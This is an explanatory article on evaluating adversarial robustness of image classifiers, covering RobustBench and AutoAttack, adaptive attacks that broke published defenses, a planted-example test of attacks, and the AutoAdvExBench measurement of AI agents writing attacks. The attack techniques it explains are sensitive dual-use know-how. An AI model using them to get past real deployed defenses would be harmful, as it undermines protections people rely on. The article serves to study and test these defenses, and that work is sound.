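AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of randomized models. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) built a network of coupled oscillators that starts from a random state. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it reached 76.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack's variant for randomized models, higher than any score on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard. But adversarial examples made for an ordinary network cut its accuracy to 70.6%, so 76.6% was clearly too high, even though AutoAttack had full access to the model. Habibi and colleagues say that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the result further.

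### The model collection

RobustBench also offers many of its models for download in a collection called the Model Zoo. Before the Model Zoo existed, researchers often tested new attacks on just two well-known defenses, and the best attacks on one of them differed by only 0.03 points. A larger collection makes it harder to design an attack that happens to suit one or two models.

In the project's README, Croce and colleagues demonstrate the collection by testing one of its models on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The model classifies 46 correctly before any attack. Foolbox's PGD leaves 29 correct, a robust accuracy of 58%. APGD with cross-entropy leaves 27, or 54%, and APGD with the DLR loss fools the model on one more, lowering robust accuracy to 52%.

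All three figures are for the same model and images, so the 6-point difference comes from the attacks. Fifty images are far too few to estimate the model's overall robustness, because the standard error is about 7 points. On the whole test set, the full AutoAttack gives 59.5%.

### When AutoAttack is too generous

Other attacks sometimes lower accuracy more than AutoAttack does, even on models that meet all three restrictions. RobustBench therefore also lists each model's "best known" robust accuracy, the lowest value from AutoAttack or any other evaluation, and ranks models by it. For most models this value is the same as AutoAttack's, or nearly so, but the exceptions include some of the models with the highest scores.

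In April 2026, a model called MeanSparse had the highest AutoAttack score, 75.28%, on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard. MeanSparse adds an operation to an already trained network. Attackers who replaced the gradient of that operation with an approximation lowered the score to 73.10%, below the original network's 73.71%. RobustBench lists a similar drop for another MeanSparse model on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, from 44.78% to 42.25%, which also moved it out of first place. Stable Neural ODE, a model that uses differential equations, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% on CIFAR-10 under adversarial examples made for a related network.

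This correction is easy to miss. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calls MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model and gives its score as 75.28%.

RobustBench also flags results that may be unreliable, which it does when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. The maintainers added this flag after Square Attack beat the other attacks by a wide margin on a defense called k-Winners-Take-All. The flag marks Stable Neural ODE but neither of these MeanSparse models, so a result without a flag can still be a few points too high.

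### Scores since 2018

The highest robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard has risen steadily. The table lists the models that set a new high when they were published, including two that predate the leaderboard.

| Published | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
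| March 2021 | real | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| ICML 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| BMVC 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| ICML 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

All seven use adversarial training. Much of the recent progress came from more training data, mostly synthetic images from diffusion models, the type of model many image generators use. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the current leader on 300 million synthetic images. According to Habibi and colleagues, the training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

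Robust models are still somewhat less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. Bunzel could match 41 CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models with ordinary networks of exactly the same design, and the robust models' clean accuracy was on average 7.9 percentage points lower.

The leaderboard seems to have nearly stopped growing. The April 2026 copy lists 98 defended models, none from a paper later than 2024, and Bunzel's July 2026 paper covers the same number. As of February 2026, Croce and colleagues had not changed the project's code for 11 months.

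At least one higher published result is missing from RobustBench. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025) reports 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. The model, a vision transformer, processes an image as a sequence of patches and was trained by ordinary adversarial training on synthetic images. AutoAttack usually works well on such models, so the score is plausible, but RobustBench has not independently checked it.

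But researchers still use RobustBench as a reference. Bunzel analyzed 186 of its models, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses RobustBench ranks to identify the models it compares. Some of RobustBench's creators also brought the leaderboard format to language models with JailbreakBench, which tracks jailbreaks and defenses against them.

AutoAttack has become slow to run as models have grown. According to *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, testing the top two CIFAR-10 models takes about 115 hours for one and 177 for the other. To save time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used three of the four attacks on a quarter of the test images, and its scores were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. The error is small, but such shortcuts reintroduce choices that AutoAttack was meant to remove.

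### Is this the right thing to measure?

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), Lorenz and colleagues criticized the most popular setting, CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They argued that this budget is unrealistically large, that the altered images are easy to detect, and that results on CIFAR-10's small images generalize poorly to larger ones.

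Croce and colleagues had already conceded that robustness to small ℓp perturbations, the family that includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞, is "necessary but not sufficient". They also warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use. In an example from their README, an ordinary model classified 74.4% of images with heavy fog correctly, while three adversarially trained models managed 22.0% to 38.8%. Averaged over fog and the other image corruptions, though, adversarial training helps. The 2021 leader scores 82.8%, against 73.5% for an ordinary model.

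The objection about the budget is only partly convincing. A model that withstands every change up to 8/255 also withstands all smaller changes, so a large budget is a stricter test of the same property. But the best model at 8/255 may not be the best at a smaller budget. Scionis and colleagues found that rankings changed greatly between budgets under ℓ2.

The detection argument is weaker. AutoAttack isn't designed to hide its changes, so a detector that catches them may still miss changes made by an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to evade it. A defense that relies on a detector needs a test that attacks the classifier and the detector together.

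The concern about small images is better supported. RobustBench covers ImageNet, but it lists more than three times as many ℓ∞ models for CIFAR-10. Transformers hold the top places on ImageNet, while WideResNets, an older kind of convolutional network, dominate the CIFAR-10 ranking. Wu and colleagues' result suggests that training data partly explains this difference, since their transformer beat the WideResNets on CIFAR-10 once it had enough synthetic images and a longer training run.

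## Attacks designed for one defense, and tests of the attack itself

RobustBench's scores are comparable because AutoAttack tests every model in the same way. For an adaptive attack, researchers instead study how one particular defense works and design an attack around what could defeat it.

An attack can be strong without being adaptive. PGD with thousands of steps and hundreds of restarts is still a standard attack if nobody has changed it to suit the defense. Against a defense that includes a detector, for example, more PGD steps may make the classifier more confident in its wrong answer but also make the images easier to detect. An adaptive attack would also try to evade the detector.

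In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues called the adaptive evaluation the most important section of any paper on a defense. They argued that running the best existing attacks with default settings isn't enough, because researchers had tuned those attacks on earlier defenses. They also saw no reason to test against an attacker who doesn't know the defense exists. Carlini and Wagner had run such tests in 2017, but only to show that some defenses failed even against such an attacker, and they later regretted not stating that purpose explicitly.

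The guidelines also collect warning signs of a faulty attack, several of which Athalye and colleagues had already listed. Besides a black-box attack beating a white-box one, the signs include:

- **The attack succeeds less often with a larger budget.** A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so a working attack can't get worse.
- **Doubling the number of steps produces more adversarial examples.** The attack had stopped too early.
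- **Random noise fools the model more often than a white-box attack.** The white-box attack is searching badly.
- **The attack fails on a randomized defense even with the randomness switched off.** Something other than the randomness is blocking it.
- **The model does better than guessing at an enormous budget.** With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture solid gray, so no model can really do this.

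An evaluation can show none of these signs and still be badly wrong. Carlini and colleagues call their full checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and note that even Mądry and colleagues' defense, one of the strongest at the time, did not meet every item.

### Thirteen defenses, all circumvented

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry, 2020) reports that the share of defense papers with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018, and then to nearly all. To find out whether the defenses had also become more robust, the four researchers picked thirteen from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences. They circumvented all thirteen and found that most added no robustness.

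The group chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, so they were not a random sample. But the group reported every defense it had selected, so it didn't keep only the ones it could break. The designers of twelve defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the designers of the thirteenth did not reply.

One of the thirteen, *The Odds are Odd*, shows how an adaptive evaluation can fall short. This defense adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the class scores shift too much. The paper claimed that it detects 71.4% of adversarial examples at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. It also reported that an attack designed to account for the noise had little success.

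Tramèr and colleagues worked out why. PGD makes the model abnormally confident in the wrong class, while attacks that look for the smallest perturbation end so close to the decision boundary that noise easily changes the label. The detector detects both effects. The designers' attack had addressed the sensitivity to noise but not the excess confidence. An attack that imitated the class scores of an ordinary image addressed both. It fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught none of the altered images, although it rejected some unaltered ones.

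### Why adaptive attacks "cannot" be automated

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot" be automated. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. An attack needs the right objective. If a high loss doesn't mean that the attack has succeeded, even a perfect search can end on an image that the defense handles correctly.
2. The right objective depends on the defense. Against *The Odds are Odd*, for example, it had to keep the model's confidence normal.
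3. The thirteen defenses had different weaknesses, and no single strategy would have broken them all.
4. An adaptive attack on one defense often doesn't carry over to the next. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without considering how to change it for their own.

These premises make a good case that no fixed attack is enough for every defense. But the conclusion also depends on the assumption that only a person can study a defense and find the right objective. The group's own finding that all their attacks used already well-known techniques gives reason to doubt this. The hard part was therefore choosing and combining the techniques, which a capable enough program might learn to do.

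Croce and Hein drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same problem and built AutoAttack, a test that needed no expert. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack only as a minimum test.

The two groups also tested at least four of the same defenses: k-Winners-Take-All, ME-Net, and two by Pang and colleagues. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of each to more than 25 percentage points below the claimed figure on at least one model, so it didn't take an expert to show that those claims were overstated. But several of the other nine defenses are meant to detect adversarial examples, and none of AutoAttack's four attacks is designed to evade a detector.

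### A hard case: k-Winners-Take-All

Both groups tested k-Winners-Take-All, a defense that deliberately makes gradients useless. Each layer of the network keeps only its *k* largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept, so the loss stays roughly flat and then jumps. The gradient describes only the small flat patch around the current image and doesn't predict the next jump.

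The groups used different CIFAR-10 networks, with almost identical ℓ∞ budgets (0.031 for DenseNet-121 and 8/255 for ResNet-18). The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network | Claimed | Test | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 52.4 | AutoAttack | 18.50 |
| DenseNet-121 | 52.4 | Square Attack, 30 restarts | 7.40 |
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 13.1 | Adaptive attack | 0 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 50.0 | Adaptive attack | 0.16 |

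AutoAttack showed that the claim for DenseNet-121 was badly wrong, mainly because of Square Attack, its only gradient-free attack, which alone lowered accuracy to 20.44%. The better of the two APGD attacks lowered it to 32.34%, and FAB failed on every image.

Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one and found that AutoAttack had still overestimated robust accuracy by at least 11 points. They call this a simple adaptive attack, though it needed little insight into the defense, only noticing that the black-box attack was doing best and running it more times.

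Tramèr and colleagues started with ordinary PGD, using Foolbox and ten times as many steps as the defense's designers had. The loss jumped around, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. After plotting the loss near a few images, they designed an attack that averaged the gradient over many nearby points. This took a lot of computation, with 20,000 gradients per step for 100 steps, or two million per image.

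This attack also showed that k-Winners-Take-All had undone the benefit of adversarial training, which AutoAttack's score for DenseNet-121 could not show. Croce and Hein measured 43.21% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 without k-Winners-Take-All. The results don't show how much stronger the adaptive attack is than repeated runs of Square Attack, because neither study used both on the same network.

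### Planting an adversarial example

Until 2022, the usual way to discredit a weak evaluation was to break the defense, which could take a lot of work. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) proposed testing the attack instead. They compared this to checking a mathematical proof, which a reader can reject by pointing out a mistake, without showing that the theorem is false.

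The 2019 guidelines had already suggested trying new attacks on deliberately broken models. Zimmermann and Brendel, with Tramèr and Carlini, turned the suggestion into a procedure that keeps the broken model as close as possible to the defended one:

1. Take a test image and make randomly altered copies of it. Some lie well inside the perturbation budget, and at least one lies exactly at its edge.
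2. Run the copies through every layer of the defended model except the last, and record the results.
3. Train a new last layer to separate the inside copies from the edge copies. It must get every copy right, or the tester skips this image.
4. Run the original attack on the modified model. The unaltered image belongs to the "inside" class. Every edge copy is within the budget but has the other label, so an adversarial example certainly exists.
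5. Repeat this for many images. The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and it must reach 0.95 to pass.
6. Let a random search try about as many images as the attack did. If it succeeds nearly as often, the test was too easy.

Because the earlier layers don't change, any gradient masking in them also hinders the attack on the modified model.

For a defense with a detector, the attack has to pass two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted examples are ones the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass, because the detector may rarely reject anything on this new task. The inverted version therefore requires an adversarial example that the detector rejects. An attack that passes both versions probably takes the detector into account.

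Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed the test. The thirteen defenses only partly overlap with the thirteen from 2020. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven defenses whose evaluations failed, and the failures of the other two led to new breaks.

For the first defense, by Sarkar and colleagues, the original attack scored 0.04. A bug had let part of the network keep changing during the attack. Fixing the bug and using more PGD steps raised the score to 1.0 and reduced the defense's robust accuracy from a claimed 60.15% to at most 1%. The second defense, by Yang and colleagues, relied on a detector that the original attack had ignored. That attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. A new attack scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from a claimed 99% to below 12%.

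Two flawed evaluations passed Zimmermann and colleagues' test. Sen and colleagues' attack worked properly, but their code made it move away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one. When the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test couldn't reveal this because the modified model always classifies the unaltered image correctly. The test was too easy when applied to Zhang and Wang's defense. Random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't make the test harder.

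The planted examples may be easier to find than the real ones, so passing the test doesn't prove that an attack is good enough, let alone that the defense is robust. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with a hard version of the test and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds. This could make the test trivial, so the comparison with random search is an important safeguard.

An attack that fails the test can still be useful. Four of the stronger attacks that broke these defenses also failed the test, including two from AutoAttack. They had found enough adversarial examples to refute the original claims, but better attacks probably exist. Every defense in the study was broken, so the study doesn't show how often the test would reject a sound evaluation of a robust model.

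### When AutoAttack's designers needed tailored attacks

Some defenses adapt to each image as they classify it, for example by trying to clean the image first or by adjusting the network's internal values. RobustBench excludes defenses that run an optimization loop at this stage, and AutoAttack was not built for them. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested nine adaptive defenses with attacks chosen for each one. The colleagues included Hein, who designed AutoAttack with Croce.

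All nine defenses were less robust than originally reported. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or 2/255 for Chen's defense. "Model alone" means the same network without the test-time defense.

| Lead author | Claimed | Measured | Model alone | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Chen | 34.5* | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Wu | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
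| Alfarra | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Shi | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Qian | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| Hwang | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Mao | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Yoon | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

*Croce and colleagues' reproduction of the original test; Chen's paper claimed about 50%.

Four of the defenses made the network slightly less robust. Yoon's defense increased robustness the most, from zero to 33.7%, but it took 176 times as long to run and still did worse than ordinary adversarial training.

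Kang's defense, Stable Neural ODE, shows how a strong standard attack can give misleading results. Its designers ran AutoAttack on the underlying network and then tested the full defense on the resulting images. But AutoAttack by default returns the original image when it fails, and the underlying network was already fairly robust, so most of the "attacked" images were unaltered. In Croce and colleagues' comparison on 1,000 images, the designers' method gave an accuracy of 60.9%. When Croce and colleagues used APGD and kept its altered images even if they had not fooled the underlying network, accuracy fell to 52.2%.

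The study supports Tramèr and colleagues' view that different defenses need different attacks. Eight of the nine final attacks used APGD, which shows how useful automated parts can be, but people still had to decide what APGD should attack and how to get a usable gradient.

### Can AI agents do the tailoring?

In 2025 researchers began to measure whether AI agents could take over those decisions. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) contains 51 implementations of published image defenses and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the budget. In the main count, an attack succeeds if it reduces the defense's accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy.

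General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses. The researchers then built an agent that split the work into four stages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it broke 11 of the 51 published defenses, or 21%, and 13 of the 24 exercises. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the exercises, breaking 18, but worse on the published defenses. (The paper gives its total there as 6 in one place and 9 in another.)

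The stages show where Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck:

| Stage | Defenses completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defense in a form suitable for attack | 31 |
| Obtain gradients | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a repeated attack work | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came at the first stage, before the agent had to attack anything. Old software was a particular problem, and no model broke any of the 16 defenses written in the first version of TensorFlow. These failures give little evidence of whether an agent can understand a defense. The later failures are closer to the kind that concerned Tramèr and colleagues. When a defense had misleading gradients, the agent never found the right workaround.

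A perfect score may be impossible because the collection includes at least one adversarially trained model, and such models can be robust enough to stay above the threshold. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for instance, keeps just over half its clean accuracy under AutoAttack. Published attacks on some of the defenses may have helped the agents, whose underlying models might have seen them in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this helped much, since giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its results.

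The 21% figure dates from March 2025, and AI agents have become much better at programming since then, so it is a poor guide to what they can do now. Even then, the agent wrote working attacks for 11 published defenses without a person studying each one, which is evidence against a literal reading of "cannot". Language models' defenses against jailbreaks probably also need to be tested with tailored attacks, and Carlini and colleagues suggest a similar benchmark for them.
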